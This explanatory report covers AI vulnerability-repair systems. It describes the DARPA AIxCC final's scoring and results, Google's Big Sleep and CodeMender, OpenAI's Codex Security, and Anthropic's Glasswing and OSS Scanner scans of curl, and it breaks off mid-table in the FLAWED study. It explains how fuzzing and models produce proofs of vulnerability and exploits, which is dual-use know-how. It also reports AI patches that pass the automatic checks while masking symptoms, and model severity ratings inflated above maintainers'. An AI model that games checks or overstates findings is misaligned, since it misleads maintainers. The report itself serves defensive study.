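# AI systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities, and what they do for cyber defense

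## The systems and the contest that tested them

AI systems for vulnerability repair search source code for security flaws, show that the flaws are real and write fixes. Most combine a large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots, with existing software testing tools. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a public contest for such systems from 2023 to 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own.

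A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. For example, a photo viewer might read a picture's width from the file, set aside enough memory for that width and then copy the picture in. If the file lists a width of ten pixels but contains ten thousand, a viewer that does not check the length keeps copying past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever lies beyond. Usually the viewer just crashes. But someone who chooses the extra data carefully can sometimes get the computer to run it as instructions, and a file built to do this is called an exploit. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, which in this case might be a single line that compares the two lengths before copying. The flaw is called a zero-day as long as the viewer's makers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it.

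Attackers and defenders look for such flaws in much the same way. They read the code for places where it doesn't check its input carefully enough, and they try unusual inputs to find one that reliably makes the program fail. A defender can send that input to the developers as evidence for a bug report, while an attacker can start building an exploit from it. Defenders still have to write a patch that breaks nothing and install it on every machine, but an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A better search tool therefore helps whoever uses it, and which side gains more depends a good deal on who uses it first and how quickly patches are installed.

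The standard automatic way to find vulnerabilities is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Testers usually fuzz one part of a program at a time, using a small piece of code called a harness to pass each input to that part. Many flaws do damage without causing a visible failure, so testers also build a sanitizer into the program to report errors such as writing outside allotted memory. An input that triggers a flaw, and so shows that it is real, is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV). A program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help is called a cyber reasoning system (CRS).

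### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to Project Glasswing

DARPA was already using the term CRS a decade ago for the entrants in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. The final was a capture-the-flag tournament, in which each team attacks the others' programs and tries to keep its own running. It lasted 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The scoring multiplied a team's points by how well it kept its programs available. Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize despite a mid-game availability crisis, Communications of the ACM reported. It then finished last of 15 against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference.

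Language models entered the field later. Google's Big Sleep, which dates from 2024, is an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. Google's vulnerability researchers at Project Zero built it with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real-world find, a memory flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite, whose developers fixed it the day they received the report. In July 2025 Google Cloud described another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers who were about to use it. Google's threat-intelligence staff and Big Sleep together identified the flaw in time to prevent the attack.

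CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, also writes patches. Business customers have had access to a preview since July 21, 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, *Now in preview*, 2026). CodeMender scans a customer's code, attacks each suspected flaw in an isolated test environment and proposes a patch, which a developer must approve before it enters the code. Google offers a version that runs on a special model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to a small set of governments and trusted partners.

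OpenAI released Aardvark in the same month, at first to selected testers. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes it as an agent that watches a code repository, inspects each new change, tries to trigger any suspected flaw and attaches a patch for human review. In March 2026 the company renamed it Codex Security and built it into Codex, its coding tool. By July OpenAI had made the command-line program open source but still restricted access to the scanner behind it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (2026). A cloud version now reviews new changes on the code-hosting site GitHub and prepares fixes, as Daws reported in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (2026).

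Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to a model, began on April 7, 2026, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). About 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code, and *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that Anthropic expanded the group in June. In October the company merged Glasswing and another of its access programs, the CVP, into three tiers, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd). By November the project had produced tens of thousands of findings, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found recorded fixes for only a small share of them.

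The information these companies publish about their systems is mostly self-reported. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the organizers planted the flaws, so they knew how many the systems missed. Every finalist had the same time and budget.

### How the AIxCC final worked

DARPA announced the challenge in 2023. ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million with hospital software in mind, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. The scored round was due to open on June 26, 2025, after three unscored practice rounds. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON that August.

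*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final. It draws on the competition database, the teams' code, and talks with the organizers and all seven finalists. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened, so nobody could restart a crashed system.

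The organizers prepared 53 challenges from real C and Java projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. Five had no harness and did not count toward the score. The other 48 contained 63 planted flaws. The organizers wrote most of these by hand, modeling them on historical flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data. DARPA counted a bug as a flaw only if an input to one of the harnesses could trigger it and cause a crash.

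Sixteen of the scored challenges were full scans, in which a flaw could be anywhere in the project. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the system received a project and a proposed change to it, and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. An old flaw in unreachable code counted if the change made that code reachable. Developers would want a full scan before a new release and a delta scan whenever someone submits new code.

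A PoV earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. To score, a patch had to stop every crash that any PoV from the teams or the organizers had produced for the flaw, and the program still had to pass its functional tests. A system could submit a patch for a flaw it had never triggered. The organizers also sent out 13 alerts in the style of a static analyzer, a tool that flags suspicious code without running it. Five of the alerts were false, and a correct verdict on whether an alert was real earned up to 1 point. A system could also submit a bundle, which linked the PoV, patch and alert for the same flaw. A complete and correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and a mismatched one lost points. The value of PoVs, patches and verdicts fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a PoV submitted halfway through the allotted time earned up to 1.5 points.

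On its own, this scoring would have rewarded a system that submitted thousands of guesses. DARPA therefore multiplied each challenge's points by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions among those that counted. The fourth power keeps the penalty small until most submissions are wrong, then makes it grow quickly. A system that is wrong one time in ten loses almost nothing, one that is wrong half the time loses about 6 percent, and one that is wrong nine times in ten loses about two thirds. Surplus patches counted as errors, but duplicate PoVs did not.

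The last-placed team, Lacrosse, is a simple example of the scoring because nearly all its output concerned a single flaw. According to Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, 42.86 percent of its submissions were correct, or three in seven. Raising the incorrect share, 4/7, to the fourth power gives 0.107, and subtracting that from 1 gives a multiplier of 0.893. Lacrosse earned 1.68 points for PoVs, 5.43 for patches and 3.62 for bundles, a total of 10.73, which the multiplier reduced to its official score of 9.59.

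### Scores, flaws and costs

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points and received $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, scored 219.4, and Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, scored 210.7. Carney reports the scores and accuracy shares below, and Zhang and colleagues report the spending and the failures.

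| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Spent | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $103,300 | No output on the Java project POI |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $39,600 | Scoring stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $31,800 | Scoring stalled after the fourth phase |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | $75,400 | None named |
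| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | $57,800 | Wrong model-budget setting, among others |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | $39,800 | Submission bug cost most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | $7,800 | Main scheduler ran out of memory |

Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place because its submissions were more accurate. Theori led by 227.0 points to 220.0 before the accuracy multiplier was applied. It then lost 16.3 points, mostly for bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, and received the third prize of $1.5 million instead of the second prize of $3 million.

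At the ceremony, DARPA reported that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). The administrators later recounted the planted flaws and revised the total to 63. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86 and 68 percent. The same page mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 that the systems found. In the semifinal, which used a different and smaller set of projects, the shares of planted flaws found and patched were 37 and 25 percent.

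These figures also pool the results of all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. Team Atlanta had the most correct PoVs, 43, so any single system proved at most about two thirds of the 63 planted flaws. Team Atlanta's own share may be lower, because some of its PoVs may have been for flaws that nobody planted.

The count of unplanted flaws, which were real zero-days in the underlying projects, also varies between accounts. DARPA first announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct ones in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues when it prepared reports for the projects' maintainers. None of the three accounts explains the differences, but sorting crashes into distinct flaws takes time and judgment, and DARPA announced its number while that work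 was still going on. Some of the 27 issues were not security problems by the project's own standards. The maintainers of POI, for instance, tell users to expect errors of any type when the software processes documents. Another of the 27 had already been reported by an existing fuzzing service.

DARPA put the average time to a patch at 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal, and the average cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle. The cost figure looks too low for most purposes. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 per task implies some 2,360 successes. The submission counts in Zhang and colleagues, which exclude duplicates, total roughly 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, of which Lacrosse alone sent over 1,200 for one flaw. A team's total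 spending divided by its correct patches may be a better measure of the price of a repair. That gives about $1,600 for Theori and $3,300 for Team Atlanta, including the cost of all the searching but not of the two years spent building the systems.

### What the ranking measured

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up, mostly because its system was more reliable. It kept scoring through all seven phases of the round, while Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark challenge in the third phase most likely triggered the drop. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, each about 21 gigabytes once built, so building them all took about a terabyte of disk space and could crash a system that managed its disks poorly. According to Theori's logs, its system was also still working on first-phase challenges during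 the third phase. This diagnosis is a hypothesis, since the teams chose which logs to send to the organizers.

The failures lower in the table were just as mundane. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta, but came sixth because a bug in how it submitted patches left it with only 14 points for them. Even the winner's system failed silently on every challenge from POI. Spending on language models correlated closely with rank, but a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring, so the correlation is weak evidence that spending more would have earned more points.

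A low score in this contest could therefore mean that a system was unable to find a flaw or that it was down when the flaw came up. A high score is more informative, since Team Atlanta's methods must have worked to earn it, but it doesn't establish how much AI skill was needed. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing and basic patching agents on the planted flaws one at a time, under laboratory conditions, and each technique on its own handled about half of them. They concluded that a team that had applied just those techniques reliably could have placed in the top three. Several of the co-authors had competed in the final, some of them for Team Atlanta, and others had worked for the contest's organizer, Kudu Dynamics. This gave them unusually good access to the data, but the winners among them also had some reason to emphasize reliability. The stalled scores, however, are in the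 official record.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws, and this pooled result is a better guide to what the AI could do than the ranking. No single system found that many, but the seven would probably have found more if all of them had kept running for the whole 143 hours. They used language models from 2025 and earlier.

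## How the systems find flaws and prove them real

Five of the seven AIxCC finalists searched for flaws in two ways at once. They ran fuzzers on inputs that language models had helped write, and they had models read the code, pick out suspicious places and build an input to test each one. The other two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, got their proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) from fuzzing alone.

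### Fuzzing with help from a model

A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, or seeds. It changes them at random, runs the program on each result and records which parts of the code ran. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over millions of runs, this usually produces inputs that pass the program's first few checks.

Some checks are nearly impossible to pass by luck, though. The photo viewer that copies a picture without checking its length might first compute a 32-bit checksum of the file's contents and reject the file if the result differs from the checksum stored there. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so blind guessing takes about that many tries on average, or about five days at 10,000 tries a second. Getting close doesn't help, because the viewer rejects a checksum with one wrong bit just as it rejects one that is entirely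 wrong. Starting from a valid photo doesn't help much either, since almost any change to the contents makes the old checksum wrong.

A model that reads the code can find the checksum formula and write a short script that builds a file and computes its checksum. The script runs in a fraction of a second, so it can supply the fuzzer with thousands of files that pass the check, each with a different picture. The fuzzer can then go back to looking for lengths and contents that cause a crash.

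Six of the seven teams used models to generate seeds. Zhang and colleagues found that all six had the models write Python scripts like this one instead of writing the inputs directly. Most did so at the start, when a model could work out the expected format from the harness. Four teams also used a model later, when the fuzzer had stopped reaching new code. Team Atlanta added a tool for this that doesn't need a language model. It treats the program's checks as equations and solves them for an input that passes.

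### Starting from a suspected flaw

When a model leads the search, language models and static analyzers first scan the code for risky operations, such as copying data into a fixed amount of memory or opening a file whose name comes from the user. Most of these are harmless, so the system has to filter them before spending money on testing. Theori's system measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. Shellphish and Lacrosse combined weighted votes from several models and tools.

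For each remaining suspected flaw, an agent tries to build a PoV. It can view the chain of function calls leading to the suspicious line and run the program in a debugger to find out where an attempt went wrong. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish divided this work between an agent that gets the program to the right line and another that makes it fail there. In the photo viewer, one agent would write an ordinary picture with a valid checksum, and the other would change the picture until its real size no longer matched its listed width. If the sanitizer then reports that the viewer wrote outside its allotted memory, that picture is the PoV. Trail of Bits skipped the list of suspected flaws and let its agent decide what to attack as it went along.

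The two kinds of search also share their results. All five teams that used both gave the model's inputs to the fuzzer, including those that had failed to trigger a flaw. An input that reaches the suspicious copy but has slightly the wrong length is a very good seed, because a few thousand random changes may be enough to trigger the flaw. Three teams also gave the model results from the fuzzer, including which code it had covered and which inputs had reached a suspected flaw without triggering it.

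Team Atlanta, the winner, set aside about three quarters of its $50,000 model budget for finding flaws and a quarter for patching them, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The team also planned to use roughly 1,500 processor cores on each full scan, which had a 12-hour deadline, and 3,000 on each delta scan, which had a six-hour deadline.

### What fuzzing alone would have found

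After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws, using 16 cores per harness for up to six hours. They repeated the experiment three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. Comparing these results with the contest results gives a rough idea of what the models added.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the finalists | Found by neither |
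|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing did well in C partly because the organizers had planted many easily triggered flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. The Java programs were harder to fuzz because they require more structured inputs, such as valid XML, and their default seeds were worse. Many of the Java flaws also make a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

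Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Of the 22 such flaws, 15 were in delta scans. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the largest project, Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines. A model can read all of such a change and reason about what it broke. Other flaws in this group were behind complicated file formats, text encodings or compression. As with the checksum, a model can read the rules for these and follow them.

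The systems probably found these 22 mainly because of their language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain added little to basic fuzzing except models, and all three found several of the 22. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer toward chosen lines of code, but this gave them no delta-scan flaws that the teams without it had missed. Still, nobody reran the systems with the models switched off, which would be the proper test. The comparison also has errors in both directions. Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew contained a flaw, which made flaws easier to find, but the fuzzer might have found more than 34 with longer runs or better seeds.

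Two of the seven flaws that nobody found were in curl. To reach one of them, an input had to survive a series of bit operations, and the other required AES encryption followed by a text encoding. A model has to get every step of such a calculation right, and small errors add up. To explain the other five, which were in Java, Zhang and colleagues point to a single harness for PDFBox, a library that reads PDF files. It contained six flaws that made the program hang or use up its memory. Hangs look much alike in crash reports, so the systems tended to discard new ones as duplicates. Hangs that were easy to trigger also kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the deeper flaws. A system could have patched the easy ones temporarily and carried on, but no team tried this.

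The finalists found 54 flaws and the two approaches together found 56, so plain fuzzing must have found two that all seven systems missed. Many such misses had mundane causes. One systemd flaw crashes the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid PoVs. Shadowsocks had five separate overflows in one function, and several systems merged them into one because the reports differed only in line numbers.

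### Aardvark and newer models

OpenAI's Aardvark, now Codex Security, works without fuzzing. According to OpenAI, the agent first reads the whole repository and writes a threat model, which describes what the project needs to protect and how its design is meant to protect it. The agent then checks each new change against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a customer first connects a repository, it also checks past changes. It tests suspected flaws by attacking them in an isolated environment, where a successful attack can do no damage.

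This is close to a delta scan, the kind of task in which the AIxCC systems most outperformed fuzzing. Aardvark also writes its own tests, so it can look for flaws that don't cause a crash. OpenAI reports that Aardvark has found logic errors and privacy problems, most of which a fuzzer would miss. These flaws are harder to prove, because no sanitizer can detect that a program has shown one customer's data to another, and someone has to decide whether the behavior was intended.

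OpenAI reports that Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but it doesn't give the number of flaws, their difficulty, or the false-positive rate. By March 2026 OpenAI had used the system to scan 1.2 million code changes, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

OpenAI's announcement gives no false-positive rate, which matters a lot because most code changes are harmless. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 percent of changes introduce a bug, or 12 in every 1,000. A scanner that caught 92 percent of them would find 11. If it also flagged just 2 percent of the 988 harmless changes, it would produce about 20 false reports, and nearly two thirds of its reports would be wrong. The 2 percent is hypothetical, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

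Some better evidence comes from a user, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. He credits Codex Security and two other AI tools, AISLE and ZeroPath, with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says that probably a dozen or more of the bugs became CVEs. He considers AI tools far better than the older code analyzers that curl had used for years.

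Models have also improved a great deal since the AIxCC final. The benchmark *CyberGym* contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, an agent receives a project's code and a written description of one flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agents in the original evaluation succeeded about 20 percent of the time. The top score passed 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Because the agent starts with a description of the flaw, the score is better evidence that models can now prove a known flaw real than that they can find a new one. Anthropic is therefore a bit generous in calling it the share of vulnerabilities that models can find.

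### How far to trust the reports

Models in AIxCC were not very accurate at classifying alerts as real or false without a PoV. Three teams relied mainly on a model's output to classify the organizers' 13 alerts. Eight of the alerts were real, so calling every alert real would have got eight right. 42-b3yond-6ug got ten right and Shellphish nine, while Lacrosse earned no points for its verdicts.

The reports that Anthropic's newer models produce are much more reliable, at least in the cases people have checked. The company pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings, decide whether they are real and rate their severity. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that by November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent. But the German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the firms had seen only about 17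 percent of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe, so the confirmation rate may well be different for the rest. It has also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this outside check.

In October 2026 Anthropic began offering unchecked reports as a regular service called *OSS Scanner*. It is free for important open-source projects that apply, and Anthropic intends it for those that already keep up with their serious vulnerability reports. Before the launch, penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 findings from an early version. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation,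 who found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly liked the ones with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

curl had a less happy experience. It joined OSS Scanner at the end of October and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email on November 5. VulnCheck published an interim count a few days later, when curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports then public, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on nine. The maintainers have since finished. They accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, according to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was backwards: the code was already correct, and the suggested change would have introduced the very flaw that the report warned about.

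Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) described a real problem, which is close to the 94.2 percent on Anthropic's dashboard. Only 11 percent of the reports described what curl considers a vulnerability. Anthropic and curl disagree much less about whether the problems exist than about how to classify them.

Part of the difference comes from each project's own threat model. Suppose a photo viewer crashes when its owner types a 10,000-letter album name. The bug is real and reproducible, but an attacker gains nothing from it if only the owner can cause the crash. The outside firms can confirm such a finding before the maintainers judge it, and Anthropic counts it as a true positive even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. When someone scanned curl with Claude Mythos Preview in May, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity.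 Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

The company had rated all 97 findings in the OSS Scanner check high or critical, but it had rated 44 of curl's 45 reports low and the other medium. This difference in severity matters because low-severity reports are closer to the line between a vulnerability and a bug, and curl recently moved that line by raising its requirements for the lowest grade. The ratings also tend to be higher than those of maintainers. KIberblick cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

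Anthropic also counts duplicates as valid, because the flaw is real even if someone else reported it first. By that definition, 96 of the 97 checked findings were true positives, but a maintainer who received all of them would have learned of only 85 new problems. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger and questioned how the true-positive rate could have risen in the meantime. Anthropic's definition explains the duplicates but not the withdrawals, though these could include findings that the outside firms never reviewed.

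The 94.2 percent is therefore good evidence that a reviewed finding is a real defect, but a poor guide to how many findings a project will treat as security problems. curl is also an unusually hard case because people and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. The exercise gave its maintainers 41 real problems to fix. But 80 percent of the reports were ordinary bugs labeled as vulnerabilities, compared with about 43 percent of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg writes that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

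## How the systems write and check patches

A repair system usually starts with a PoV and the sanitizer's report on it. For the photo viewer, the report points to the line that copies the picture past the end of the memory set aside for it. The system has to change the code so that the copy is safe and people can still open their photos.

### The repair loop

According to Zhang and colleagues, all seven AIxCC finalists used much the same loop. The system works out the cause of the flaw, writes a change, rebuilds the program and runs the PoV again. If the program no longer fails, the system runs the project's own tests to see whether the change broke anything else. Only 42-b3yond-6ug skipped this step. If a patch fails at any point, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Most systems check that a passing patch doesn't duplicate an earlier one before submitting it.

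Finding the cause can be difficult because a program may fail far from the mistake. The viewer might fail at the line that copies the picture, even though that line is correct, because an earlier part miscalculated the picture's size. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish each built a separate component for finding the cause. The systems relied heavily on the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed. A program stuck in an infinite loop gives a much less useful trace, and four of the seven Java flaws that nobody patched were infinite loops.

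Developers exchange code changes as diffs, which list the lines to remove and add. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models write worse patches when they have to produce a diff directly. To avoid this, a system can have the model rewrite the whole function and then compute the diff itself. Theori's system records each edit separately, so it can undo a bad one without starting over.

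Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when any agent produced a patch that passed. It allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and for one Wireshark flaw the build took most of that time. Shellphish instead kept all the passing patches and ranked them.

The basic loop can accept a bad patch. Suppose a model patches the photo viewer by making it refuse any file with more than 5,000 pixels of picture data. The PoV contains 10,000, so the viewer rejects it and the patch passes the check. But a file that lists a width of 10 pixels and contains 4,000 still overflows the memory, and the viewer now refuses ordinary large photos.

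Most of the teams tested their patches on several PoVs before submitting them, which would expose the overflow if one of the PoVs were small enough. Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain also fuzzed the patched program briefly (five minutes for Shellphish) to look for inputs that still made it fail. Neither check helps much with the large photos, because a viewer that rejects a valid file doesn't crash. The project's tests would reveal that problem only if one of them opened a large photo.

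Three teams therefore had a language model judge the patches. Team Atlanta's judge checked whether a patch fixed the cause of the flaw, while Shellphish's looked for superficial fixes and side effects. Fuzzing Brain used a judge only for patches that were written without a PoV and so could not be tested in the usual way. A judge can flag 5,000 as an arbitrary limit even if no test covers it, but it can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the patch.

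Some patches also fixed vulnerabilities for which the system had no proof of vulnerability (PoV). Three systems did this for overflows in shadowsocks, because their models identified all five overflows as the same mistake and corrected each one.

Systems built for patching may not have much of an advantage over ordinary coding agents. Xu and colleagues tried several specialized designs and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC. Claude Code repaired 16 and the best specialized design repaired 13, although Claude Code's model generated far more text. They counted a repair as correct if it stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests, so an expert might reject some of the 16.

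### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender uses a larger set of checks. Popa and Flynn (2025) explain in *Introducing CodeMender* that it runs on the company's Gemini Deep Think models and has a debugger and a code browser for tracing the cause of a flaw. It can fuzz a program, analyze the code without running it, and observe the program as it runs. It also has SMT solvers, which work out whether any values could satisfy a set of conditions. For the photo viewer, a solver might show that no combination of width and file length can still cause an overflow.

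Another of CodeMender's tools is differential testing, which runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. This could catch the patch that refuses large photos, because the old viewer would open a photo that the new one rejects. CodeMender also has a language model compare the original and changed code and look for anything the change might have broken. In one published example, this model found that a rewritten function no longer behaved like the original, and CodeMender corrected it.

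Popa and Flynn describe one flaw where the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. CodeMender traced the problem to that code and fixed it by changing a few lines. To fix another flaw, it had to modify a project's custom system for generating C code.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest with 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. The 72 fixes are good evidence that CodeMender can write patches that experienced developers will accept. But Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the reviewers discarded or the maintainers turned down, so we can infer little about how often an unreviewed patch is correct.

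CodeMender can also rewrite code to protect it against flaws that nobody has found yet. DeepMind tried this on parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. CodeMender added annotations that tell the compiler how much memory the program may access through each pointer (a stored memory address). The compiler then adds checks that stop the program before it goes outside those limits. With such a check, the photo viewer would stop at the end of its allotted memory even if its developers had never noticed the missing length comparison.

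Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, in an iPhone attack that required no action from the victim. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made this flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated parts of the library. That is plausible, because the bounds checks work without anyone knowing where the flaws are. But a malicious image could still stop the program, and the checks don't prevent other kinds of flaws, such as using memory the program has already released.

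Adding the annotations can cause compiler errors and test failures. CodeMender has to fix these and then check that the rewritten functions still do the same job.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

In their laboratory test of basic patching agents on the planted flaws, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often bad patches passed the automatic checks. They tested Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Experts read the patches that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46 percent).

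One of the rejected patches was for Commons Compress, a Java library that handles archives such as ZIP files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. An attacker can disguise a link so that it leads outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive. The right repair is to check where each link leads and refuse those that leave the folder. The rejected patch instead replaced relative links with absolute ones, so a link to "the file next to this one" might become a link to "/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg". The patch stopped the attack and passed the tests, but the link would break if the user moved the folder or sent it to someone else.

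Other patches only hid the symptom. Some agents stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of iterations without correcting the reason it never ended. A patch for the image library libavif removed the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

The two top-scoring systems in the contest did better. About 16 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, as were 21 percent of Trail of Bits' patches. These rates aren't fully comparable with the other two, because they are based on the contest's measure of submission accuracy, which also counted surplus patches as errors. None of Shellphish's patches were wrong, but it submitted relatively few and filtered them strictly.

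Newer models have improved on these results. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, tested ten combinations of coding agent and model current in February on the same 63 flaws. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws (71 percent), compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20 percent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, down from 38 percent.

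The reviewers found 145 wrong patches. The most common problem was changing the program's normal behavior, which 55 patches did, while 38 treated the symptom instead of the cause and 28 added a check that was too weak. Some patches had more than one of these problems.

Team Atlanta also had a model choose among patches from several agents. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those from the best single agent, and choosing among three worked about as well as choosing among ten. The model can probably recognize a correct patch more easily when it can compare it with a clumsy one. But choosing among patches doesn't help when all of them are wrong.

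Better tests would catch more of these mistakes, but a test covers only behavior that someone thought to write down. For the Commons Compress patch, for example, the tests had never required a relative link to stay relative. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that even a formal specification never fully describes what people want from a program.

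### The dispute over FLAWED

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study with much worse results, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in programs including Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose flaws made public between March and May, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The developers' own fix for each flaw also had to have changed several files, functions or code paths.

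Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, 20 for every combination of three working environments and nine prompts. Some of the prompts contained incorrect information, to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the problem. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes the rest:

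| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed unrelated behavior | 20.1% |
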